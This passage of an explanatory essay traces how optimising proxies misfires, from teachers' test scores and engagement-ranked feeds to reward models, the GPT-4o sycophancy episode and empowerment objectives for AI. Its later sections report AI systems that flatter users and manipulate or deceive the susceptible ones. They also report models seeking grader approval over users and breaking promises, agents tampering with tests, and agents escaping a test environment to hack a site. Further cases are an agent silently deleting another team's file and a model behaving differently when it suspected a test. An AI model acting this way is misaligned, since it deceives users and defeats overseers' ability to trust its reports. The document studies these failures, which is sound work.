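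State scores are still useful for identifying which states are improving faster. After allowing for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between changes in state scores and changes in NAEP scores. NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, so its two-year changes are imprecise. The true NAEP change can be estimated by taking the change in state scores, correcting for the usual gap between the tests and moving the result towards the average. This estimate has a typical error of 0.037 standard deviations, compared with 0.045 for NAEP's own figure. So even a biased test can improve decisions if officials know how much to discount it.

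### What scores predict

People care about reading and arithmetic partly because these skills help pupils later in life, so a better way to check the proxy is to follow pupils into adulthood. The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff did this with data from New York City. They measured each teacher's value-added, which is how much more the teacher's pupils improve than their earlier scores and other characteristics would predict. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults.

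This is strong evidence that the scores measured something that mattered. Other researchers have since tested whether value-added accurately predicts teachers' effects, using data from North Carolina and Los Angeles, and reached similar results. But a good predictor can still leave out much of what teachers do. Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) also measured teachers' effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils repeated a year. Teachers who improved these were often not the ones who raised scores, and teachers' effects on behaviour predicted whether pupils finished high school better than their effects on scores did.

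Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, linked school records in North Carolina to arrest and court records. A teacher's effect on test scores was related to whether pupils later went to college, but not to whether they were later arrested. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance reduced later arrests, and their pupils also did better academically in the long run. A school that chose teachers only by their effect on test scores would therefore miss some of those who most reduced later arrests.

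The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose one teacher adds $5,000 to each pupil's lifetime earnings by raising test scores, and another adds the same amount by getting pupils to attend school and behave. Value-added measures the first teacher's contribution but not the second's. It is useful for comparing teachers who are alike in other ways, but someone who used it alone would consistently undervalue teachers like the second.

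### When the scores begin to count

Most of the New York data came from years when value-added had little effect on teachers' careers. The link between scores and adult success may weaken once teachers have a reason to raise scores by other means. Muralidharan and Sundararaman explain this risk with a simple model of two kinds of teaching. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 2 units of learning and 1 point to the test score, while an hour of drilling adds half a unit of learning and 2 points.

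| Teacher | Hours of good teaching | Hours of drilling | Learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hard-working, no bonus | 15 | 5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Hard-working, no bonus | 30 | 10 | 65 | 50 |
| Hard-working, with bonus | 10 | 30 | 35 | 70 |

Without a bonus, both teachers spend three-quarters of their time on good teaching. The harder-working one produces more learning and higher scores, and a researcher who compared them would find that each extra point is associated with 1.3 more units of learning. The bonus then leads the harder-working teacher to drill for most of the week, and the score rises by 20 points. At that rate, learning should rise by 26 units, but it falls by 30.

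The researcher's figure was correct for the teachers it described, whose pupils' scores differed because some teachers worked harder. The bonus changed why scores differed. How much this matters depends on how much pupils learn from drilling. If an hour of drilling added 1.8 units of learning, the same change in the hard-working teacher's week would reduce learning only from 78 to 74, and three more hours of drilling would make up the difference. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think Indian schools may be close to this situation.

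The American psychologist Donald Campbell had warned about both problems in the 1970s. Campbell's law predicts that using a statistic to make decisions will create pressure to corrupt it and will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell thought test scores could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but would lose that value if high scores became the goal.

Pressure to raise test scores can lead to cheating and other manipulation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the city attached serious consequences to its tests. They also cite a study in which some Virginia school districts put more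 calories in school lunches on test days.

Corrupting the score doesn't always damage the teaching. In Kenya the formula score rose much more than learning did, but pupils didn't clearly lose anything. There is better evidence of damage from New York City, which gave value-added a larger role in deciding which teachers got tenure, a status that makes them much harder to dismiss. *Screening with Multitasking* (Dinerstein and Opper, 2022) found that teachers raised their value-added in response and did less of the work that didn't count towards tenure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift when tasks compete for effort.

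But the pressure also had a benefit that Campbell's law wouldn't predict. The teachers who raised their value-added most were those best able to improve the outcomes that didn't count, so more of them got tenure. Suppose Ana adds 6 units to test scores and 6 to everything else, while Ben adds 7 and 1. If neither responds to the policy, a committee that considers only scores will choose Ben, although Ana does more for her pupils. Once they know that scores decide tenure, Ana moves effort from her other work and adds 9 to scores and 2 to everything else. Ben has little other work to give up, so he adds only 7.5 to scores and nothing else, and the committee chooses Ana.

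Dinerstein and Opper estimate that this response removed 28% of the loss in selection that comes from observing only part of what teachers do. Pupils taught before the tenure decision are worse off, because Ana neglects part of her work while trying to impress the committee. Later pupils benefit if she returns to her old way of teaching once she has tenure. She would have much less reason to do so if her pay depended on test scores every year.

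## AI systems trained on clicks and approval

A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores may still limit test drilling because she cares about her pupils. A program that ranks social media posts by their score on a formula has no such concern. It protects something valuable that the formula leaves out only if doing so happens to raise the score.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies would like to show users posts they value, but users seldom say which posts those are. Companies instead train their ranking programs to predict engagement, meaning actions users take often, such as clicking on a post, replying to it or lingering on it. In April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

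Training a system on clicks treats what people do as evidence of what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by asking people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The extension hid these tweets while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

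Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and how it made them feel about each side. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the user follows.

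The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.75 more among political tweets. They made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24) and made readers feel worse about their own (by 0.17). But they also made readers slightly happier (by 0.12), so the ranking seems to favour strong feelings in general.

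Engagement partly reflected what people wanted. Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that judged the ranking by time spent would not have noticed the problem with political tweets.

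One reason may be that people often reply to posts because they dislike them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X (formerly Twitter) has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose the algorithm predicts that 10% of users will like a calm post and 0.2% will reply to it, while 4% will like a provocative post and 1% will reply to it. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the calm post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 and the provocative post scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31. The provocative post ranks higher, although fewer than half as many users are expected to like it.

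Epstein and colleagues compared the values of 715 American X users, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values that posts in their feeds expressed. The accounts people followed tended to post things that matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts tended to go against users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly.

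Users' likes and reposts matched their values well, while their replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which people argue with posts they object to and the program then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies. If they are right, much of the trouble comes from the weight the company gives to replies, and less from its use of engagement in general.

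### Asking people what they want to see

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets they had collected. They gave a tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if the reader didn't and 0 if the reader was indifferent, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty available. This feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

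But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from those opponents. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side. Readers' stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and may leave out goods such as hearing from people who disagree with them.

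This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, attacks on opponents became much rarer and the feed was no more one-sided than the other two. Their pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of it. Readers might have welcomed polite opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

It is less clear whether any of this changes people for long. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over up to three months. But the experiment could not show whether ranking leads people to write angrier posts. If it does, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too, so comparing them with people who have ranked feeds will understate the harm.

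### From human ratings to a reward model

Chatbot developers have a similar difficulty, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can compare two answers and say which is better, so developers collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers.

In the usual version, the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

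probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score)).

If the first answer scores 3 and the second scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible.

The developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, called best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to each question, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

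Developers who want good answers rely on two proxies. The first is people's ratings of answers, but raters may prefer an answer that only looks right. The second is a reward model, which has to predict how people would rate answers, even those unlike any they have rated.

### When more pressure makes answers worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the second gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies.

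As they pushed the proxy score up, the gold score first rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. To measure the pressure they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score for best-of-n follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly further pressure reduces that rate. For reinforcement learning, d inside the brackets becomes the natural logarithm of d, so the turn is more gradual. Both α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models.

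Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers, and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formula then gives these results, with the gold score set to zero for a single answer:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

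Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Going from 100 answers to 1,400 adds very little, and going beyond that makes the chosen answer worse even though its proxy score is higher. The gain peaks at d = α/2β (2.5 here) and disappears at d = α/β (5 here). Developers could avoid the loss by stopping at the peak, but they can't find the peak from the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

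Ordinary bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because if that were the only error, the answer with the highest proxy score would still be the best choice on average. Gao and colleagues think extreme values are mainly responsible. For example, the reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where more words help. They compare this to a proxy that ignores some relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on uncounted goods.

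The study used versions of GPT-3, which were far weaker than the models of 2026. It also used the gold model in place of people, so it left out any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

Later work has found the same pattern with newer methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one written by a person. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole problem.

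Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how much difference more ratings would make. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the possible gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and at most 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data doesn't quite double the limit. The limit stops rising once K reaches about 2.6 with 600 comparisons, or about 8.7 with 300,000.

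In their experiments, the best gold score a reward model could achieve grew with the number of comparisons roughly as this predicts. These experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. The results suggest that how hard developers can safely optimise grows only slowly as they collect more data.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally tested whether what people approve of is good for them. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within days it was clear that the new version was much too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began to restore the previous version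 on Monday 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

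An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the other 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal still has more weight.

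OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In tests before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, though some of its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and user-test results and released the update.

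The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that the model had just been trained to increase. Using the Texas state test to find out whether teachers were teaching to it would have been a similar mistake. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence in the process that didn't depend on users' approval.

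OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the user trials looked good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes. (Its earlier post had promised changes to training and to the model's instructions as well.)

### Users who are easy to manipulate

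Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

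Training on user approval can produce a model that manipulates only susceptible users, because this can win more approval than answering everyone honestly. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. An honest answer wins approval from 70% of users, while a manipulative one wins it from 95% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest. A model that manipulates everyone gets an average approval of 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 20%, or about 22%. One that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 70%, or 70.5%, slightly more than the 70% it would get by answering everyone honestly.

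That is only half a percentage point more than an honest model gets, and a company comparing two versions on a small group of users could easily miss the difference. Training can still reinforce the behaviour, because every conversation with a susceptible user rewards it by much more than half a point.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models simulated the users, and real people may be harder to recognise or to fool. The study demonstrates a risk of training on approval, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to manipulate users.

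### Learning to pursue the proxy itself

A model can flatter people without knowing that someone is rating it. If training rewards flattery, flattery becomes more common, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o requires only this. The proxy is at fault here because it gives too little weight to honesty. But a model can also learn that a grader scores its work and do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

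The two models would behave differently if they came to believe that raters now penalised flattery. The one with only a habit of flattery would continue until someone retrained it. The reward-seeking one would stop at once, and would start again if it came to believe that raters had gone back to rewarding flattery.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking in roughly this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed those preferences. A copy that adopts whichever style it believes the grader prefers is putting the grader before the users.

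Højmark and colleagues did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. They also gave the grader a different preference from another party's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the users.

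They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Conflicts between two parties other than the grader showed little or no such trend.

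Another test measured honesty: the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
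|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test might have made training look like an improvement.

These results come from unreleased versions of an older model, and mostly from coding tasks. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The invented documents may have affected behaviour without changing beliefs about the grader, although Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets closely to reduce this risk. In a separate experiment, they trained a different model to cheat on tests, which made it much more responsive to the grader and raised the average gap from 33 points to 86.

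Reward-seeking is harder to correct than an omission in what raters consider. If raters have been ignoring honesty, developers can tell them to consider it, and training will then favour honest answers. A reward-seeking model will also become more honest, but only where it expects somebody to check. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to an honest one and gets the same scores, so there is no reason to expect more training to remove the reward-seeking.

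Models might also pursue the score for different reasons. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid being changed by further training. Similarly, one student may come to care about a law school's rank itself, while another cares about it only because employers do. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both follow the grader while it is monitoring them. They could behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

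### How often current models cheat

Many models are now agents, which carry out long tasks using other software. An agent can often raise its score without doing the work, for example by changing the test it is supposed to pass. Developers call this reward hacking. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

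Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further results from the same test and also describes the Hugging Face case.

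| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The model that cheated most did so almost 80 times as often as the one that cheated least. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, but rates also vary widely within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% for Google DeepMind. Some of the most capable models of late 2026 rarely cheat in these tests, so training capable agents with rewards does not inevitably make them cheat often.

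The figures don't distinguish between a proxy that omits something we value and a model that pursues the proxy itself. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring as cheating, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a different kind of case. An agent asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may not have been thinking about a grader. It did what it was asked, but the task's measure of success left out the other team's work.

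Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its evaluations of what models can do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That model is older than those at the top of Gray Swan's list, but the tasks also differed, so comparing the figures can't show how much newer models have improved.

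A model that seldom cheats alone may cheat much more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

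After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Even on a new problem with no record of what teammates had done, 70% of the agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent's cheating rate thus depends partly on what the agents around it have been doing, and tests of single agents can't measure that influence.

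Low rates are also less informative if models can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user and a grader preferred different styles of code. GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote the code the user's way. A model that really put users first would have written the same code. To tell whether a model puts users first or is responding to a suspected test, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader, but Gray Swan's test only counts the model's actions.

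## Human power as a goal for AI

Training an AI system on people's approval teaches it what they reward, which may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. Some researchers propose that AI systems should increase people's power to get whatever they value, rather than guess what that is.

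Power here means the ability to reach many different goals. It is mostly a means, so an AI system that maximised people's power would be maximising a proxy, much like a judge who maximises wealth. Defenders of the idea think this proxy is safer because power is useful for almost any end, an argument made in the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. A painter, a parent and a mountaineer want different things, but they can all use good health, savings and free time.

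Suppose an assistant thinks its user is 60% likely to want tea and 40% likely to want coffee. If it makes tea, the user gets the right drink 60% of the time. If it instead offers a button for each drink and the user presses the wrong one 5% of the time, the user gets the right drink 95% of the time. The buttons are better unless the assistant can predict which drink the user wants with more than 95% accuracy.

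Power also has an advantage over wealth, Posner's proxy, which may do nothing for poor people until a legislature redistributes it. Power also does nothing until someone uses it, but the people who use it are the ones it is meant to help.

### Equal means, unequal abilities

Philosophers have argued about all-purpose means before. John Rawls wanted to compare people's shares in society without judging their aims, so he compared their primary goods, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. These goods include income, wealth, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect.

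The economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. In *Equality of What?* (1979), he argued that human diversity is a problem for Rawls's idea of equality as well as for the utilitarian one. Suppose a town gives everyone the same bus pass. Someone who can climb steps can use it to reach 64 places, but a wheelchair user can reach only 8. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

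Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, notes that Rawls set disability aside by assuming citizens whose needs and abilities are "within the normal range". An AI system that serves the public can't make that assumption. The problem also extends beyond disability. A commentary on Sen from Ethical Politics points out that someone who must spend money on protection from crime and disease is worse off than someone who lives in a safe and healthy place.

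An AI system that measured people's power by their money would repeat the mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what people can reach.

### Empowerment on a grid

The usual measure, called empowerment, dates from 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses later. This is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry about its later situation. If every action has a certain result, this is simply the logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains:

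empowerment = log₂ (number of reachable situations).

Suppose a robot on a large grid can move one square up, down, left or right each turn, or stay where it is. After two turns in the open, it could be on any of 13 squares, so its empowerment is about 3.7 bits. Starting in a corner, it could reach only 6 squares, which gives about 2.6 bits. If walls surround its square, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero bits.

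Empowerment measures control over outcomes, so varied outcomes alone don't raise it. A robot on a conveyor belt that carries it to random squares may end up anywhere, but its empowerment is zero because its actions make no difference. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a language model given the full definition and the data still tended to mistake diverse outcomes for empowerment and gave inflated scores.

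In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment. In the survival game Crafter, this led to behaviour such as building a house. The result supports the claim that power serves many ends. It also shows why it matters whose power an AI system increases, because an assistant that maximised its own power would have a reason to collect resources that people need.

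### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham designed a measure for AI systems that affect many people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with a wide set of goals a person might have. For each one, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they wanted to, allowing for their mistakes, their knowledge and other people's behaviour. They then combine these probabilities:

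one person's power = log₂ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever they choose has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over a larger number of doubtful ones.

The measure also gives a robot a reason to explain itself. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and its user has two buttons. If the robot does A without asking, only one outcome is possible and the user has 0 bits of power. If the robot reacts to the buttons but hasn't labelled them, the user has to guess, which gives log₂ (2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If it labels them and commits to obeying, a user who makes no mistakes has 1 bit.

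**Across people.** Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to concentrate power in a few hands, so adding up everyone's bits won't do. They convert each person's power back into an effective number of options, X, which is 2 for someone with 1 bit. The score at any moment is

score = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η,

where η is slightly more than 1. An extra option therefore counts for much more if it goes to someone who has few. Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum in brackets is 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, that person's term rises from ½ to 1. The sum is then above 1 even if the second person gains a million options, so the robot has no reason to make the trade.

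This protection holds only against the gains of one other person. If two other people each go from two options to five, their terms fall by 0.6 in total, which outweighs the first person's loss of 0.5. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general rule that if the formula raises each X to a power ξ, the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who also start with two options can't outweigh the loss. Protecting someone's last choice against the gains of 1,000 such people would take a ξ of about 10, while the 2025 paper uses 1.

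The robot adds up the scores for all later moments, giving somewhat less weight to the distant future. Because η is above 1, a period when people have very little power lowers the total more than an equally large gain at another time raises it. This discourages the robot from leaving people helpless now in return for great power later.

Under soft maximisation, the robot usually chooses the action with the best expected total. All the totals are negative, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the size of its total raised to the power −5. It takes the better of two actions about 62% of the time if their totals are −1 and −1.1, and 97% of the time if they are −1 and −2. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation because they want the robot to explore, and because they fear that their measure misses some subtle part of power that full maximisation would drive to a terrible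 level. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on uncounted goods as support for this concern.

Softness helps most when a harmful action looks only slightly better than a sound one. If an error in the measure makes the harmful action look twice as good as the alternatives, the robot will still choose it nearly every time.

### Experiments with robots and programmers

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know this goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can be useful without guessing a person's goal. The grid had only one person, so the experiment didn't test the penalty for inequality. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on larger-scale estimation and testing.

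In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained Empower, a coding assistant for real users. They reasoned that programmers exert little influence when they type code that anyone could have predicted, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To find that point in existing programs, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, and kept the longest one whose probability was above a threshold. If each next word has a probability of 90% and the threshold is 50%, the assistant learns to write six words (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) and leave the seventh to the programmer.

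In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would enjoy using Empower more than the same model without this training, whose suggestions were cut off at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. When a language model played the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without the stopping rule.

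These are good results for a way of deciding when to stop, but they are weaker evidence about maximising power, because Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on predictability, a rough stand-in for empowerment. The programs were also answers to competition problems, so the study can't show whether programmers gain or lose skill over months of use. How empowered people feel may not settle that question either. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in three countries. The users consistently linked their chatbot use to greater agency, but Beacock and colleagues warn that the feeling may not turn into lasting ability.

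### When more options make someone worse off

An extra option can hurt even a perfectly rational person if other people react to it. A cashier who can't open the safe is of little use to a robber, so giving the cashier the combination may put them in danger. *Harmful Options* gives the argument that an extra option can't hurt a perfectly rational person, since they can ignore it if they don't want it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) thought the assumption behind this argument was false, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* notes.

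Heitzig and Potham can answer part of this objection. A robot with a good model of robbers would expect the cashier to lose power later, and would keep the combination to itself. Their measure also accounts for people who make mistakes. Suppose someone is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With two options, their effective number of options is 2 × (7/8)² = 1.53. This number peaks at 2.04 with six options and falls back to 1.53 with 18. A robot that maximised this person's power would therefore offer about six options, whereas one that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

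But the measure counts these harms only when they reduce power. If a long menu makes someone anxious without affecting what they can achieve, the robot has no reason to shorten it, because happiness itself isn't counted. *Do we have too much choice?* describes a view on which extra choice stops improving well-being or autonomy at roughly the level that well-off people in rich countries enjoy. If that is right, a power-maximising AI system would keep increasing such people's power long after this had stopped helping them. They could tell it to stop, which is an advantage over a proxy that nobody controls, but they would first have to notice that it was no longer helping.

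People also want to use up their power. Someone who spends their savings or has a child gives up other options, and may be right to do so. Zhao argues that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise, and gives the extreme example of someone who wants to die and can't.

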